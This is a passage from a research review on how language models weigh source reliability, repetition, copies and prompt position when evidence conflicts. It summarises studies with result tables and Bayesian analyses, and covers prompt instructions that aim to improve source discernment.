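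The test balances reliability across levels of popularity, so differences in reliability can't explain the effect of popularity. Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that models learned to use popularity as a shortcut for trustworthiness. Recognition may also contribute to the effect. A model's training data probably contains a lot about a famous newspaper and little about a small local one, so the model would have little basis for giving weight to the small one even if its record were excellent.

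### Misjudging a source and not applying the judgement

A model could ignore reliability because it doesn't know which outlets are reliable, or because it doesn't use what it knows. To distinguish these failures, Ashkinaze and colleagues prompted models to rate the source from 0 to 1 and then revise their answers accordingly. The models' ratings correlated at 0.41 with the outlets' published reliability scores, so the models knew something about the outlets but misjudged many of them.

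With the same prompt, the change in a model's answer correlated at 0.089 with the published scores and at 0.46 with the model's own ratings. Because 0.46 is far below 1, Ashkinaze and colleagues conclude that models also fail to apply their ratings. But a correlation of 1 isn't a realistic target, because the measure uses raw changes, which depend mostly on the size of the numbers.

The 0.46 may also overstate how far the ratings guided the answers. The prompt gives the claim before it asks for the rating, so a model that finds a number implausible may for that reason both rate the outlet low and keep its own answer. The correlation with the published scores is slight evidence of this, since it is about half the 0.41 × 0.46 = 0.19 expected if an outlet's reputation affected the answers only through the ratings. One explanation is that a model rated the same outlet differently from claim to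 claim. Asking for all the ratings before showing any claims would remove this problem.

### Reconciling the two tests

Different models are unlikely to explain much of the gap, since both studies included Qwen2.5 7B and 14B. The wording of the prompt isn't a promising explanation either. "[Outlet] said the answer is 72" resembles hearsay, which Jhang found models tend to discount, so Ashkinaze and colleagues repeated part of the test on GPT-4.1 Mini and GPT-5 Mini with different wording. They either told the model that it had verified the outlet's claim on the web or showed it the claim as a search result. Source discernment stayed between 0.00 and 0.04. With 2,000 trials for each version, the test could have missed an increase of a few hundredths, but not a large one.

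The difference in scoring explains more of the gap between the two studies' results. Schuster and colleagues compare the probabilities of two answers, so they can detect a preference too weak to change the model's choice. Ashkinaze and colleagues can only detect a change in the model's numerical answer, and models often repeated their first answer. Still, insensitive scoring can't account for the whole result. A propensity of 0.51 means that the more reliable outlet produced the larger change more often than the less reliable one by only 2 percentage points. Even if 80% of pairs were ties, the split would be 11% to 9%, so the more reliable outlet would have produced the larger change in 55% of the pairs that weren't tied.

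Two differences between the designs remain. Schuster and colleagues compared broad types of source, while all 132 outlets in Learn2Discern are news sites, a single type in Schuster and colleagues' ranking. Schuster and colleagues also made the model choose between two documents, while in Learn2Discern the model has to give up its own answer. Two smaller studies help separate these explanations, because one used broad labels against the model's own answer and the other used named sites on conflicting documents.

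### Expert labels

In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) tested Grok-3 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V3.1 on 900 yes-or-no questions. Each prompt included a line such as "I asked 9 domain experts the same question and they all answered NO". Other versions attributed the answers to friends or to other language models. A random draw decided whether the group was right, so experts were correct no more often than friends.

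In a second experiment, one person and one language model gave the tested model opposite answers. Bajaj and Tiganj counted how often the tested model switched to the person's answer, out of the cases in which it changed the answer it had given without advice.

| Questions | Followed nine wrong experts | Followed nine wrong language models | Changes that sided with an expert | Changes that sided with a friend |
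|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 37% | 16% | 91% | 40% |
| Multi-step reasoning | 39% | 16% | 95% | 38% |
| Moral judgement | 64% | 39% | 81% | 28% |

Friends had about as much influence as language models in the first experiment and less in the second. The tested models changed their answers in only 4% to 13% of cases in the second experiment, so the last two columns describe a minority of trials.

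Following nine unanimous experts is usually sensible, although Bajaj and Tiganj call it harmful when the group is wrong, and nothing in the prompt revealed that these experts were guessing. For Llama 3.3 70B on reading comprehension, nine wrong experts shifted the log-odds by 7.97 towards their answer, compared with 3.70 for nine language models and 2.31 for nine friends. If the nine answers were independent, those weights would be correct for experts who are each right 71% of the time, language models 60% and friends 56%, which are not excessive levels of trust. A better objection to the model's behavior is that the passage was in the prompt, so the model could have checked the answer itself.

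Calling a source an expert still has some effect on a newer model. In *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (2026), a model gives an answer and then learns that another source disagrees. GPT-5.6-terra reversed its answer 3.6 percentage points more often when that source was called an expert than when it was given a neutral description of similar length, a difference that was only just significant. For GPT-4o mini, the difference was 3.0 points. Adding a rationale to the expert's disagreement had a larger effect, increasing reversals by 13 to 36 points across five models, and Llama 3.3 70B lost 28 points of accuracy.

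Models don't always find a source more credible because it has a respected title. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) repeats an experiment in which people rated meaningless but profound-sounding statements as more credible when they came from a scientist than from a spiritual guru. The models found the guru more credible. In the most extreme case, a Qwen model gave the scientist's statements the lowest possible rating every time and the guru's at least 4 out of 7. When the statements used the vocabulary of physics instead, the guru lost credibility. These models responded to whether the speaker suited the words, a crude version of judging a source by the kind of claim it makes.

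### Dates, websites and page design

Chiang and Lee (2024) ran an earlier test of named sites on conflicting documents in *Do Metadata and Appearance of the Retrieved Webpages Affect LLM's Reasoning*. They gave models from 2023 and 2024 two pages with opposite answers to a yes-or-no question. So that the models couldn't answer from memory, they had GPT-4 generate 125 questions about things that don't exist, such as a "PantheraX genome project" to edit the genes of leopards. They then swapped one label, such as the site name, between the two pages and checked whether the answer changed.

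The table shows how many percentage points more often a model answered "no" when the page supporting "no" had the better label. The date labels were April 2024 and April 2020, and the prompt included the current date. The site labels were web addresses on Wikipedia and WordPress, which mostly hosts personal blogs.

| Model | Newer instead of older | Wikipedia instead of WordPress |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | +73 | +9 |
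| Claude 3 Sonnet | +73 | −9 |
| Llama 3 8B | +66 | +6 |
| Llama 3 70B | +45 | +5 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | +18 | 0 |

The large effect of the date shows that these models could use the labels. They also chose Wikipedia as the more trustworthy site when Chiang and Lee asked them directly. When the models had to explain their answers, many mentioned the sites, but swapping the sites had no significant effect on any model. Results were similar for CNN and NaturalNews, a site known for fake news.

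Chiang and Lee also showed four models screenshots instead of text, with one page in plain HTML and the other in a designed layout. Claude 3 Haiku answered "no" 79% of the time when the page supporting "no" had the better design, and 10% of the time when it had the worse one. GPT-4o did not show this effect. Haiku's result is not good evidence that it trusts good design, because its explanations never mentioned the layout and often misreported what the plain page said. Giving Haiku the text along with the screenshots reduced the difference from 69 points to 26.

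Together, the four studies suggest that the type of label matters more than the type of conflict.

| | Broad label | Named site |
|---|---|---|
| Document against document | Consistent preference (Schuster and colleagues) | Little effect (Chiang and Lee) |
| Claim against the model's own answer | Large effect (Bajaj and Tiganj) | Almost no effect (Ashkinaze and colleagues) |

These four studies used different models and questions, so comparing them can't settle the matter. A single experiment that used both kinds of label in both kinds of conflict could settle it. Still, the pattern makes sense, because the word "expert" marks the source as good in the prompt itself, while a site's name only helps if the model recalls the site's reputation and applies it without being asked.

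### Encyclopaedia articles against fan fiction

*The SMeL Test* (Synthetic Media Literacy Test; Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) looks like an exception because it names websites and finds large effects. Ahdritz and Kleiman had GPT-4o write documents about invented government agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of seven sources. These ranged from Encyclopaedia Britannica and the *New York Times* to Reddit, the anonymous forum 4chan and a fan fiction site. Each document had a matching web address and appeared among irrelevant pages in the prompt.

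The test has three tasks. In the first, only an unreliable document contains the answer, and the model should reply that it doesn't know. In the second, a reliable and an unreliable document give different figures, such as an agency budget of $11 billion in Britannica and $9.5 billion in a short story. In the third, the model writes a factual summary and should leave out anything that only the unreliable document contains. The table gives the error rates for fan fiction, with Britannica as the reliable source.

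| Task | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o4-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan fiction alone | 99.8% | 71.3% | 96.7% | 99.8% |
| Two conflicting figures | 24.3% | 6.7% | 2.3% | 2.8% |
| Summary | 29.5% | 6.7% | 33.5% | 48.7% |

The three models that reason before answering did much better than GPT-4o at choosing between two figures. Size mattered less within a family, as Llama 3 70B arguably did worse than Llama 3 8B on that task. The most striking contrast is between the first two rows, where OpenAI's o3 almost always chose Britannica's figure over the short story's, but repeated the story's figure almost every time when the story was the only source. It could rank the two sources, but it didn't treat the story as too unreliable to use. By the Bayesian standard, a source that is no better than a guess should add nothing, whether or not a better one is available.

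These results don't contradict the weak effect of site names, because every prompt told the model to judge the quality of its sources and discard poor ones. The documents also differed in style as well as address, so a model could have rejected the short story because it was obviously a story. Swapping the addresses while keeping the texts the same would show how much the address contributed.

Ahdritz and Kleiman also ran a test in which the sources differed less in style. They paired 413 Reuters articles with articles on the same events from unreliable sites, and inserted a trivial contradiction, such as the colour of a politician's shirt. Error rates rose to 43% for Llama 3.3 70B, 29% for GPT-4o and 24% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The test counts "I don't know" as an error, and Gemini gave that reply in about 22% of cases, so it seldom chose the unreliable article. But when the researchers asked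 it to elaborate, it typically identified Reuters as more trustworthy and still did not give Reuters' answer.

Gemini's reasoning in the summary task shows how a claim from an unreliable source can end up in a summary. Gemini noted that a fan fiction page was creative writing and needed corroboration. Its draft still said the agency might run grant programmes, which only the story had suggested, and the final summary named the story's "Climate Resilience Grant Program".

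### Health evidence

*Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025) tests models on health questions, using real documents of known quality. The documents come from two public collections, from 2020 and 2021, that score every page, with higher scores for helpful and credible pages and negative scores for harmful misinformation. The paper keeps only questions with at least one helpful, credible page and one harmful page, and adds adversarial documents that imitate realistic misinformation.

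Amirshahi (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Adversarial and Conflicting Evidence*, tested six models on these collections, using eight types of document and three ways of phrasing the question. Helpful documents brought the share of correct answers close to 100%. Adversarial documents written from scratch could bring it close to zero, and they lowered it more than existing harmful web pages did. Adding a single helpful document to adversarial ones made the answers much more accurate. Bad evidence misled the models less on COVID-19 than on other health topics, perhaps because their training data covered it more.

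A second study by Amirshahi tested how five models verified COVID-19 claims and news rumours. The models often reversed their verdict when a document contradicted it, and when they received two conflicting documents, the order affected the result. Following the only document available can be reasonable when a model couldn't answer correctly without it, but it is harder to defend on health questions the model would have got right on its own. These studies define reliability by the quality of each page, not its publisher's reputation, so they show that models can fail to recognise bad evidence, but they don't measure how much weight models give to a source's name.

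### What deployed assistants cite

All of these tests give the model its sources, but a deployed assistant also has a search engine, which may filter out bad ones. In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) audited ChatGPT (both the GPT-4o and GPT-5 versions), Perplexity and Qwen Chat. They took 100 claims that fact-checkers had debunked, on health, climate change, US politics, the war in Ukraine and local issues, and asked every assistant about each claim in six ways. Half of the prompts came from a user who wanted to check the claim and half from a user who believed it. They then rated the cited sites, mainly using scores from Media Bias/Fact Check, which rates news outlets.

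| Assistant | Credible citations | Low-credibility citations | Sources per chat | Chats citing disinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.2% | 2.3% | 14 | 14% |
| GPT-5 | 71.4% | 2.0% | 20 | 15% |
| Perplexity | 86.3% | 0.7% | 6 | 3.5% |
| Qwen Chat | 80.0% | 1.1% | 8 | 4% |

The first two columns exclude unrated sites, and the remaining citations were to sites of mixed quality. GPT-5 cited over three times as many sources as Perplexity, so it had more chances to include a bad one, but the percentage of its citations that went to low-credibility sites was also about three times as high. On the war in Ukraine, one of the worst topics, the four assistants together cited about 130 disinformation sources, roughly three quarters of which had links to Russian propaganda outlets.

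These rates are much lower than the laboratory results might suggest, but the audit tested only claims that fact-checkers had already covered. This made the test easier because the assistants could find and cite the fact-checkers' articles, and 16% to 35% of all citations went to fact-checking sites. New false claims have no such articles yet. The audit also can't separate the search engine's effect from the model's. An assistant may cite few bad sites because its search engine never returned them, in which case the low rate doesn't show how the model weighs sources.

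GPT-5 automatically switched to a slower "thinking" mode in 58 of its 600 chats. In those chats, 86% of the rated citations were credible, compared with 70% in the others. This fits the better results of reasoning models in the SMeL Test, but GPT-5 may have switched modes more often on questions with better sources.

An assistant may cite a page only to rebut it, so Vykopal and colleagues checked which pages supported the statements in each answer. Low-credibility pages supported 1.4% of GPT-5's statements, 1.2% of GPT-4o's, 1.0% of Qwen Chat's and 0.1% of Perplexity's. But in the few Qwen Chat answers that used at least one low-credibility source, such sources supported about 60% of the factual statements.

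## Testing whether repetition outweighs source quality

The same article often appears on many websites. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) found near-copies at another outlet for 18.9% of 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019. They labelled 150 of the matched pairs, and most were wire-agency stories or articles shared between papers with the same owner. The true share is probably higher, because the sample held only about 28% of the full collection and the matching program misses articles that a language model has reworded.

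A search system can give a model several copies of one report. The extra copies should add no evidence, while agreement between separate sources should add a lot. Many models from 2024 and 2025 got this wrong, and a second copy of a poor source's report was often enough to outweigh a better source. Some models from late 2026 do much better, at least when the prompt states where each report came from.

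### Copies, sources and names

Schuster and colleagues tested whether models respond to the number of sources or the number of texts. They started with a conflict between a government office and a social media user, then added a second copy of the table, a second user's name, or both to the social media side. The figures below are the average changes across the 13 models, in percentage points, from the baseline of one user and one table.

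| | One table | Two identical tables |
|---|---|---|
| One user | 0 (starting point) | 30.04 |
| Two users | 6.17 | 33.90 |

All 13 models switched from the government's answer to the social media answer when the social media table appeared twice, even if both copies came from the same user. They kept favouring the government's answer when the social media table appeared only once but its heading named two users.

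A second table was therefore worth 28 to 30 points, and a second name only 4 to 6. If the probabilities start out even, the copy adds 1.39 to the log-odds, the second name adds 0.25, and the two together add 1.65, almost exactly the sum. The models seem to give weight to texts and names separately, and far more to texts. (This is a rough calculation, since the published figures average the sizes of the shifts over very different models.)

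Both weights look wrong. A copy should add zero, but these models treated it like an independent source that is right 80% of the time. A second independent user should add as much as the first. If such users are right 70% of the time, each should add 0.85 in log-odds, more than three times what the second name added. The evidence for this second error is weaker, because the heading leaves unclear whether the two users checked the fact separately. If one copied the other, the second name should add nothing.

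Repetition also helped tables with no source. In Gemma 3 4B, a second copy of an unsourced table shifted the answer by 45.9 points, more than enough to outweigh the model's preference for a government table. The effect was even larger when neither side had a source, so the source labels still had some influence.

### The same words in one record or four

A second copy makes the prompt longer as well as more repetitive. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) changed only whether the same 160 words of evidence for one answer appeared as one record or four. They tested Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B, Phi-4-mini and Mistral-7B.

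Splitting one source's words into four records raised the probability of the answer they supported by 10 to 33 points, although nothing was repeated. Merging the words of four sources into one record lowered it by 9 to 32 points. Part of this effect came from the extra headings and separators. When every prompt had the same six slots and the same length, spreading the words over four slots instead of one still raised the probability in all 16 comparisons, but only by 0.6 to 13.3 points.

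The software had removed any indication of how many sources the words came from before the models saw the prompt, so merging the sources wasn't an error of judgement by the models. The same applies to splitting. A search system that returns four windows of text from one long page will give that page extra influence, even if no one intended it.

In a test closer to a marketing campaign, Liu and colleagues also wrote four texts in different genres that all restated one brief about an invented product. Spreading these texts over four slots produced a gain of 10 to 27 points in three of the models and a loss of 4 points in Mistral-7B.

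### Reprints from several outlets

Metales and colleagues showed four models news reports that made claims about invented people, then asked whether the claims were true. The models saw no opposing reports. The table shows how often they accepted 80 false claims.

| Evidence in the prompt | Llama 3.2 3B | phi4 14B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
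| Three identical reports, one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Three identical reports, three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Three differently worded reports, three outlets | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Three identical reports, three outlets, with a table of origins | 42% | 88% | 49% | 1% |

Llama 3.2 3B responded to the number of outlets but not to repetition by a single outlet. Schuster and colleagues found the reverse, with one user's copy producing nearly all of the effect. The two tests differ in too many ways to explain the reversal, but they show that different kinds of repetition can have different effects. Adding copies also didn't always increase acceptance, which fell to 44% for Llama and 50% for phi4 with ten identical reports.

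Gemini 2.5 Pro gave identical copies little or no extra weight (the rise from 64% to 76% isn't significant), but it accepted every claim when the three reports were worded differently. Different wording is weak evidence of separate reporting, because a language model can now reword an article in seconds.

The table of origins showed that all three reports came from the same wire story, but it gave no instructions for using that information. Gemini 2.5 Pro then rejected almost every claim. This was an overcorrection, even though the claims were false. Three copies of a story count as one report, so acceptance should have fallen back to about 64%. If an unverified wire story isn't enough to support a claim, the single report shouldn't have been enough either.

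Acceptance of the claims didn't rise in any of the four models when Metales and colleagues attributed the identical reports to Reuters, the Associated Press and BBC News instead of invented outlets. It fell to 55% for phi4 and 50% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both models accepted at least 95% of the claims when those organisations worded their reports differently, so they may have treated identical text from three rival organisations as suspicious.

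### When following the majority is correct

Weaker sources can rightly outweigh a better one if they are independent. Two independent sources that are each right 70% of the time together provide as much evidence as one that is right 84% of the time. If two social media users are independent and each right 70% of the time, siding with them against a government office is therefore correct when the office is right less than 84% of the time.

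Gemma 3 4B's preference for the government over one social media user was so weak that two independent users should easily outweigh it, so the reversal with two users and two tables may be reasonable. However, the models also reversed when one user's table was repeated and failed to reverse when two users were named above a single table, and both of these were mistakes.

To weigh repeated claims correctly, a model needs information about where the reports came from. Bara (2026) proves in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* that no rule can be correct for both copies and independent reports if it uses only what the reports state and how accurate each one is. Suppose that two reports both state X, that each is right 70% of the time, and that the prior probability of X is 50%. The probability of X should then be 0.70 if one report is a copy of the other and 0.84 if they are independent. The rule gives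 the same answer in both cases because its input is the same, so it must be off by at least 0.07 in one of them.

Real pages contain more clues, such as credit lines, dates and shared mistakes. But the number of publishers or AI systems that agree is, on its own, a poor guide to how much independent evidence there is. Kawada and Kellis (2026) point out in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* that three AI agents that share a model family or a document collection may provide much less independent evidence than their three messages suggest.

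### Distinct pages and paraphrases

Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, studied larger groups of real web pages. His collection, GroupQA, has 1,635 controversial yes-or-no questions with about nine pages each. When DeepSeek-R1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen3-32B and a Gemini 2.5 model were given all the pages for a question, they gave the answer that most pages supported 68% to 73% of the time. The models could often have given that answer without any pages, so this isn't strong evidence that they followed the majority.

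A second experiment gave the models only pages that contradicted their original answer. The pages were either distinct or paraphrases of a single page.

| Model | Changed answer, distinct pages | Pages needed | Changed answer, paraphrases | Paraphrases needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 1.52 | 76.5% | 2.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 63.7% | 1.44 | 75.6% | 2.24 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9% | 1.27 | 69.8% | 1.67 |
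| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 1.34 | 73.7% | 1.95 |

Naphade concludes that repeating one argument can be more persuasive than offering separate support. The paraphrases did change more answers, but when an answer changed, the models needed fewer distinct pages than paraphrases. The paraphrases may have changed more answers because the distinct pages ran out. The questions average fewer than five pages on each side, while a model can write enough paraphrases to reach the test's limit of ten documents. Comparing the two conditions at the same number of documents would settle this.

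The paraphrases should have had far less effect than they did. After the first page, a paraphrase adds no new evidence, yet the models often changed their answer only after reading a second one.

### Comparing models with an exact answer

Many real reports are neither copies of each other nor fully independent. If two journalists separately interview the same witness, the second interview adds some evidence, but less than an interview with a new witness would. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, built a test in which it is known exactly how much evidence the second report should add.

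Each problem has a hidden yes-or-no fact and two sources, and each source issues three reports. A source is right with probability a, and each of its reports misstates the source's view with probability e. Shao and colleagues varied a and e to keep each report's accuracy at 65% while changing the correlation between the errors of one source's reports from 0 (independent) to 1 (copies). The model receives all of these numbers in the prompt and must answer with a probability.

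If all three reports from one source state X, they multiply the odds of X by

[a(1 − e)³ + (1 − a)e³] / [(1 − a)(1 − e)³ + ae³]

At a correlation of 0.3, a is 0.749 and e is 0.199, so the three reports raise the odds by a factor of 2.87. The logarithm of that factor is 1.05, compared with 0.62 for one report, so the three reports are worth 1.70 independent ones. Starting from 50%, they should raise the probability of X to 74%. Counting them as independent would give 86%, and counting them as one report would give 65%.

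The table compares the correct values with the weights that Shao and colleagues estimated for Claude Haiku 5.5.

| Correlation between reports | Correct worth of three agreeing reports | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.91 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 2.64 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 2.18 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.91 |

Haiku counted three copies as almost three reports. Some of this is a general overreaction to evidence, since Haiku also gave too much weight to independent reports. Two older open-weight models did worse. Qwen2.5 32B counted three copies as 3.4 reports, and Gemma 3 27B counted them as 5.5. GPT-6 Luna made the opposite error. It gave three agreeing reports less weight than a single report deserves at the two middle levels, and its most common answer was the starting probability from the prompt.

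Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came within 0.001 of the exact probability in all but one or two of 2,976 problems. They were the only two of the six models that ran with reasoning turned on, which probably explains much of their accuracy, because the prompt contained everything needed to calculate the answer.

Web pages don't come with a figure for their correlation with other pages. In a follow-up on 998 of the problems, Shao and colleagues withheld a, e and the correlation and described the dependence only in words. Opus 5.5 matched the exact probability in 319 cases and GPT-6.1 Sol in 435, but both still seemed to discount related reports by roughly the right amount. Opus 5.5, for example, valued three agreeing reports at 1.86, when the correct figure was 1.70.

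### Newer models and the origin of reports

In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) tested models on 300 main scenarios about everyday facts, such as which cabinet holds a binder. Messengers pass on records made by observers. The prompt states which record each message comes from and doesn't ask for any calculation. The researchers first repeated a message, then had a second messenger pass on the same record, then gave that messenger a separate record. The table shows how far each step moved the models' choices, in percentage points.

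| Model | Same report repeated | Second messenger, same record | Separate record |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | −23.0 | −1.3 | 42.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 75.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | −2.7 | 6.7 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −7.0 | 8.3 | 20.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.3 | 9.7 | 27.0 |

The first two columns should be zero, because repeating a report or adding a second messenger provides no new evidence. GPT-5.4 came close, and for most of the other models the separate record mattered much more than either addition. The exception is Claude Opus 4.7, where the repeat and the second messenger together moved the choice by 27.0 points, as much as new evidence did. It's unclear why repeating a report made GPT-6 Sol less likely to accept it.

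Besides counting records correctly, a model must consider how reliable the observers are. In another part of the test, two observers disagreed, one of whom had been right in seven of eight earlier cases and the other in four of eight. GPT-5.4 identified the better observer every time, but swapping the observers' track records changed its choices by only 6.3 points. The same swap changed GPT-6 Sol's choice in every scenario. When Zhang and colleagues varied track record and independence together, GPT-6 Sol's choices followed track record almost completely, and independence moved them by less than one point. So the older of these two OpenAI models relied mainly on independence, and the newer one on track record.

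### Position in the prompt

In the usual "needle in a haystack" test, a model must find one fact hidden in a long document. Kurfali and Östling (2025), in *Conflicting Needles in a Haystack*, hid three contradictory facts. The models, including commercial ones, almost always picked one confidently without mentioning the conflict. They favoured repeated facts and facts that came later. Naphade found the opposite order effect in GroupQA, where the first few pages had the most influence.

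The direction of the order effect seems to depend on the model. Zhang and colleagues swapped the order of two reports while keeping the stated times of the events the same. Qwen3.5-27B chose a claim 44 points more often when it came last, while the smaller Qwen3.5-9B chose it 21 points more often when it came first. Order changed the choices of GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6 by less than 3 points. GPT-6 Sol relied on the stated time of the event instead, which is usually right.

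Order can also distort tests of repetition. In one of the experiments by Liu and colleagues, merging four independent texts into one record reduced their influence on Qwen3-8B by 41 points in one order and increased it by 50 in the other. The average of −4 obscures these opposite effects.

Showing the tables in every possible order doesn't fully remove the effect of position bias. If one claim appears in two tables and its rival in one, the repeated claim comes first in two thirds of the orders and last in two thirds. A model that always followed the first table and ignored repetition would therefore choose the repeated claim 67% of the time instead of 50%. That 17-point shift is more than half of the 30 points that Schuster and colleagues measured. Position bias can't explain their whole result, since most models are far from always following one position, but it probably inflates the figure.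 Reporting the results for each order separately would show by how much.

### The illusory truth effect

People also tend to believe what they have heard before. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect, which Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino reported in 1977. Later experiments found that a single repetition can be enough to produce the effect, that knowing the facts doesn't prevent it, and that it can outweigh the credibility of the source. Schuster et al. and Naphade both compare their results with this effect.

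The effect in models only partly resembles the one in humans. The usual explanation for the human effect is familiarity. A person who meets a statement again finds it easier to process and mistakes that ease for truth, often having forgotten its source. A model, however, has both copies and their labels in the prompt at the same time. Familiarity also wouldn't explain why splitting a text into four records makes it more persuasive when no words are repeated, or why Llama 3.2 3B ignored three copies from one outlet but accepted three copies from three different outlets.

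A better comparison may be what Yousif, Aboody and Keil called the "illusion of consensus" in 2019. They found that people fail to distinguish agreement among independent sources from agreement that traces back to a single source. Repetition during training would be a closer parallel to familiarity itself, since a claim can appear many times without the model keeping a record of who made it. Churina and colleagues tested this in 2025 by further training Qwen 2.5 models on text with a growing share of false claims, and found that the models' answers changed sharply as the share rose.

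## Instructions that ask the model to judge its sources

The simplest remedy is for an operator to add a few sentences to the prompt telling the model to be careful, which doesn't require retraining the model or changing the search system. Researchers have tried this against unreliable outlets, repeated claims and impossible statistics. Several of the instructions changed how much models relied on a source, but often for good sources as well as bad ones.

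### Measuring trust before and after

To judge an instruction, a tester needs to measure how much the model trusts faulty evidence and sound evidence, each with and without the instruction. A good instruction produces selective discounting, meaning that it lowers the model's trust in faulty evidence but not in sound evidence.

In one trial, Pradhan and Goley gave Claude Opus 4.5 a list of statistical checks before it read the workplace chat. The figures are the analyst's average Source Preference Index (SPI), where 1 means the model fully adopted the analyst's estimate.

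| Analyst's statistics | SPI without checklist | SPI with checklist | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.68 | 0.50 | −0.18 |
| Impossible | 0.67 | 0.28 | −0.39 |
| Difference | 0.01 | 0.22 | +0.21 |

The checklist fails the strict standard because it reduced the weight the model gave sound statistics by about a quarter. But it reduced the weight of impossible statistics more, so sound ones got almost 1.8 times as much weight. If both scores had fallen by the same amount or percentage, they would have been no more than 0.01 apart.

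Whether that is worth the cost depends on how common faulty evidence is. If misplaced trust and withheld trust do equal harm, the checklist helps when the share of faulty evidence is above

loss for sound / (loss for sound + loss for impossible) = 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.39) = 32%

This calculation assumes that 0.68 was the right amount of trust in the sound analyst. The chat has no true answer to check that against. If 0.68 was too high, the break-even share is lower.

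### Four prompts for conflicts with memory

In Learn2Discern, Ashkinaze and colleagues compared a plain prompt with four others on the same 13 models from 2025 and earlier. The plain prompt allowed only a number as the reply, while the others also required a written rationale.

- **Step by step:** the model reasons before it gives its final answer.
- **Rating first:** the model rates the outlet's reliability from 0 to 1, then changes its answer significantly, moderately or minimally to match.
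- **Bayesian:** the model treats its first answer as its prior belief and the outlet's reliability as the strength of the new evidence, with the same three sizes of change.
- **Checking the first answer:** the model states whether its first answer was correct and keeps it if so.

Asking the model to rate the source first improved source discernment to 0.089, compared with 0.03 overall. The chance to reason probably doesn't explain this gain, because the step-by-step prompt gave the model the same chance, and its only reported gains were on two measures related to truth.

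Ashkinaze and colleagues recommend that deployed systems include instructions like these, but the evidence for the rating prompt is weaker than their recommendation suggests. A score of 0.089 is still small, even allowing for a measure that understates discernment, and a correlation can't show that the model selectively discounts unreliable outlets. The correlation rises if the model moves less for unreliable outlets, but it can also rise if the model moves more for every outlet and most for the reliable ones. In that case, the model would also accept more false claims from unreliable outlets. Reporting the average movement for reliable and unreliable outlets separately, with and without the prompt, would show which happened.

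The Bayesian prompt improved source discernment, but it made models change their answers by too much. They often abandoned correct answers, so truth discernment fell. The wording may be partly responsible, because it includes no instruction to consider how sure the model was of its first answer, which Bayes' rule requires. If a model is 99% sure that New York has 62 counties, and an outlet that is right 90% of the time says 72, the model should still be about 92% sure of 62, assuming those are the only two possibilities.

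The Bayesian prompt also includes an instruction to make partial changes. These suit measurements with random error, such as two estimates of a length, but a moderate move from 62 towards 72 gives 67, which neither side supports. This can't fully explain the overshooting, though, because the rating prompt includes the same kind of instruction and Ashkinaze and colleagues single out only the Bayesian prompt for overshooting.

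Asking the model to check its first answer improved correct defense, meaning that models kept more of their correct answers. A model that never changed its answers would get a perfect score on this measure, and would even do well in Learn2Discern as a whole. Models moved wrong answers away from the truth slightly more often than towards it, and in another 8.2% of trials they abandoned a correct answer. Refusing every change would therefore prevent more harmful changes than helpful ones, but only because most claims in this test are false. With search results that are mostly right, the opposite would probably be true. A fair test of this prompt therefore has to count the helpful changes it prevents.

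### An instruction to ignore repetition

Schuster and colleagues tried an instruction on conflicts between documents in which models had favored a social media user's table over a government office's information once the table appeared twice. They told the models to identify which sources supported each option and assess their credibility, and added, "Simple repetition of information should not influence your choice."

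Asking the Qwen2.5 models, from 2024, to judge their sources strengthened their preference for the government office and weakened the effect of repetition. In most cases, it still didn't restore the ranking of sources that the models had shown without repetition.

The instruction reduced the influence of one user's repeated table more than that of two users with identical tables. That difference is in the right direction, but no wording could have specified exactly how much to discount the second user, because the prompt didn't show whether the two users were independent.

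This trial may understate what the instruction can do, because the models couldn't write out the assessment it called for. A model that reasons before answering might follow it better. On the other hand, the repeated tables were word-for-word copies, which are the easiest kind to notice. A reworded copy isn't "simple repetition", and Metales and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted every false claim when three outlets each stated it in different words.

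### From general caution to a checklist

Pradhan and Goley tested three instructions on the same six models, in chats where the analyst disagreed with the other three sources. The general instruction was to think carefully and evaluate all sources critically. The statistical one was to check that each source's statistics were internally consistent and to flag any that weren't.

The checklist had three checks: whether the reported precision fits the sample size, whether any correlation or effect exceeds the known ceiling for that kind of data, and whether the method suits the study. The model had to give less weight to any source that failed one. Pradhan and Goley call the checklist deliberately unrealistic because its author must know the flaw in advance. It seems more realistic than that, since an operator could write these checks for almost any collection of quantitative reports.

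The table shows how each instruction changed the analyst's SPI.

| Model | General, impossible | General, sound | Statistical, impossible | Statistical, sound | Checklist, impossible | Checklist, sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +0.01 | +0.03 | −0.24 | −0.05 | −0.39 | −0.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +0.03 | +0.08 | −0.15 | −0.17 | −0.45 | −0.30 |
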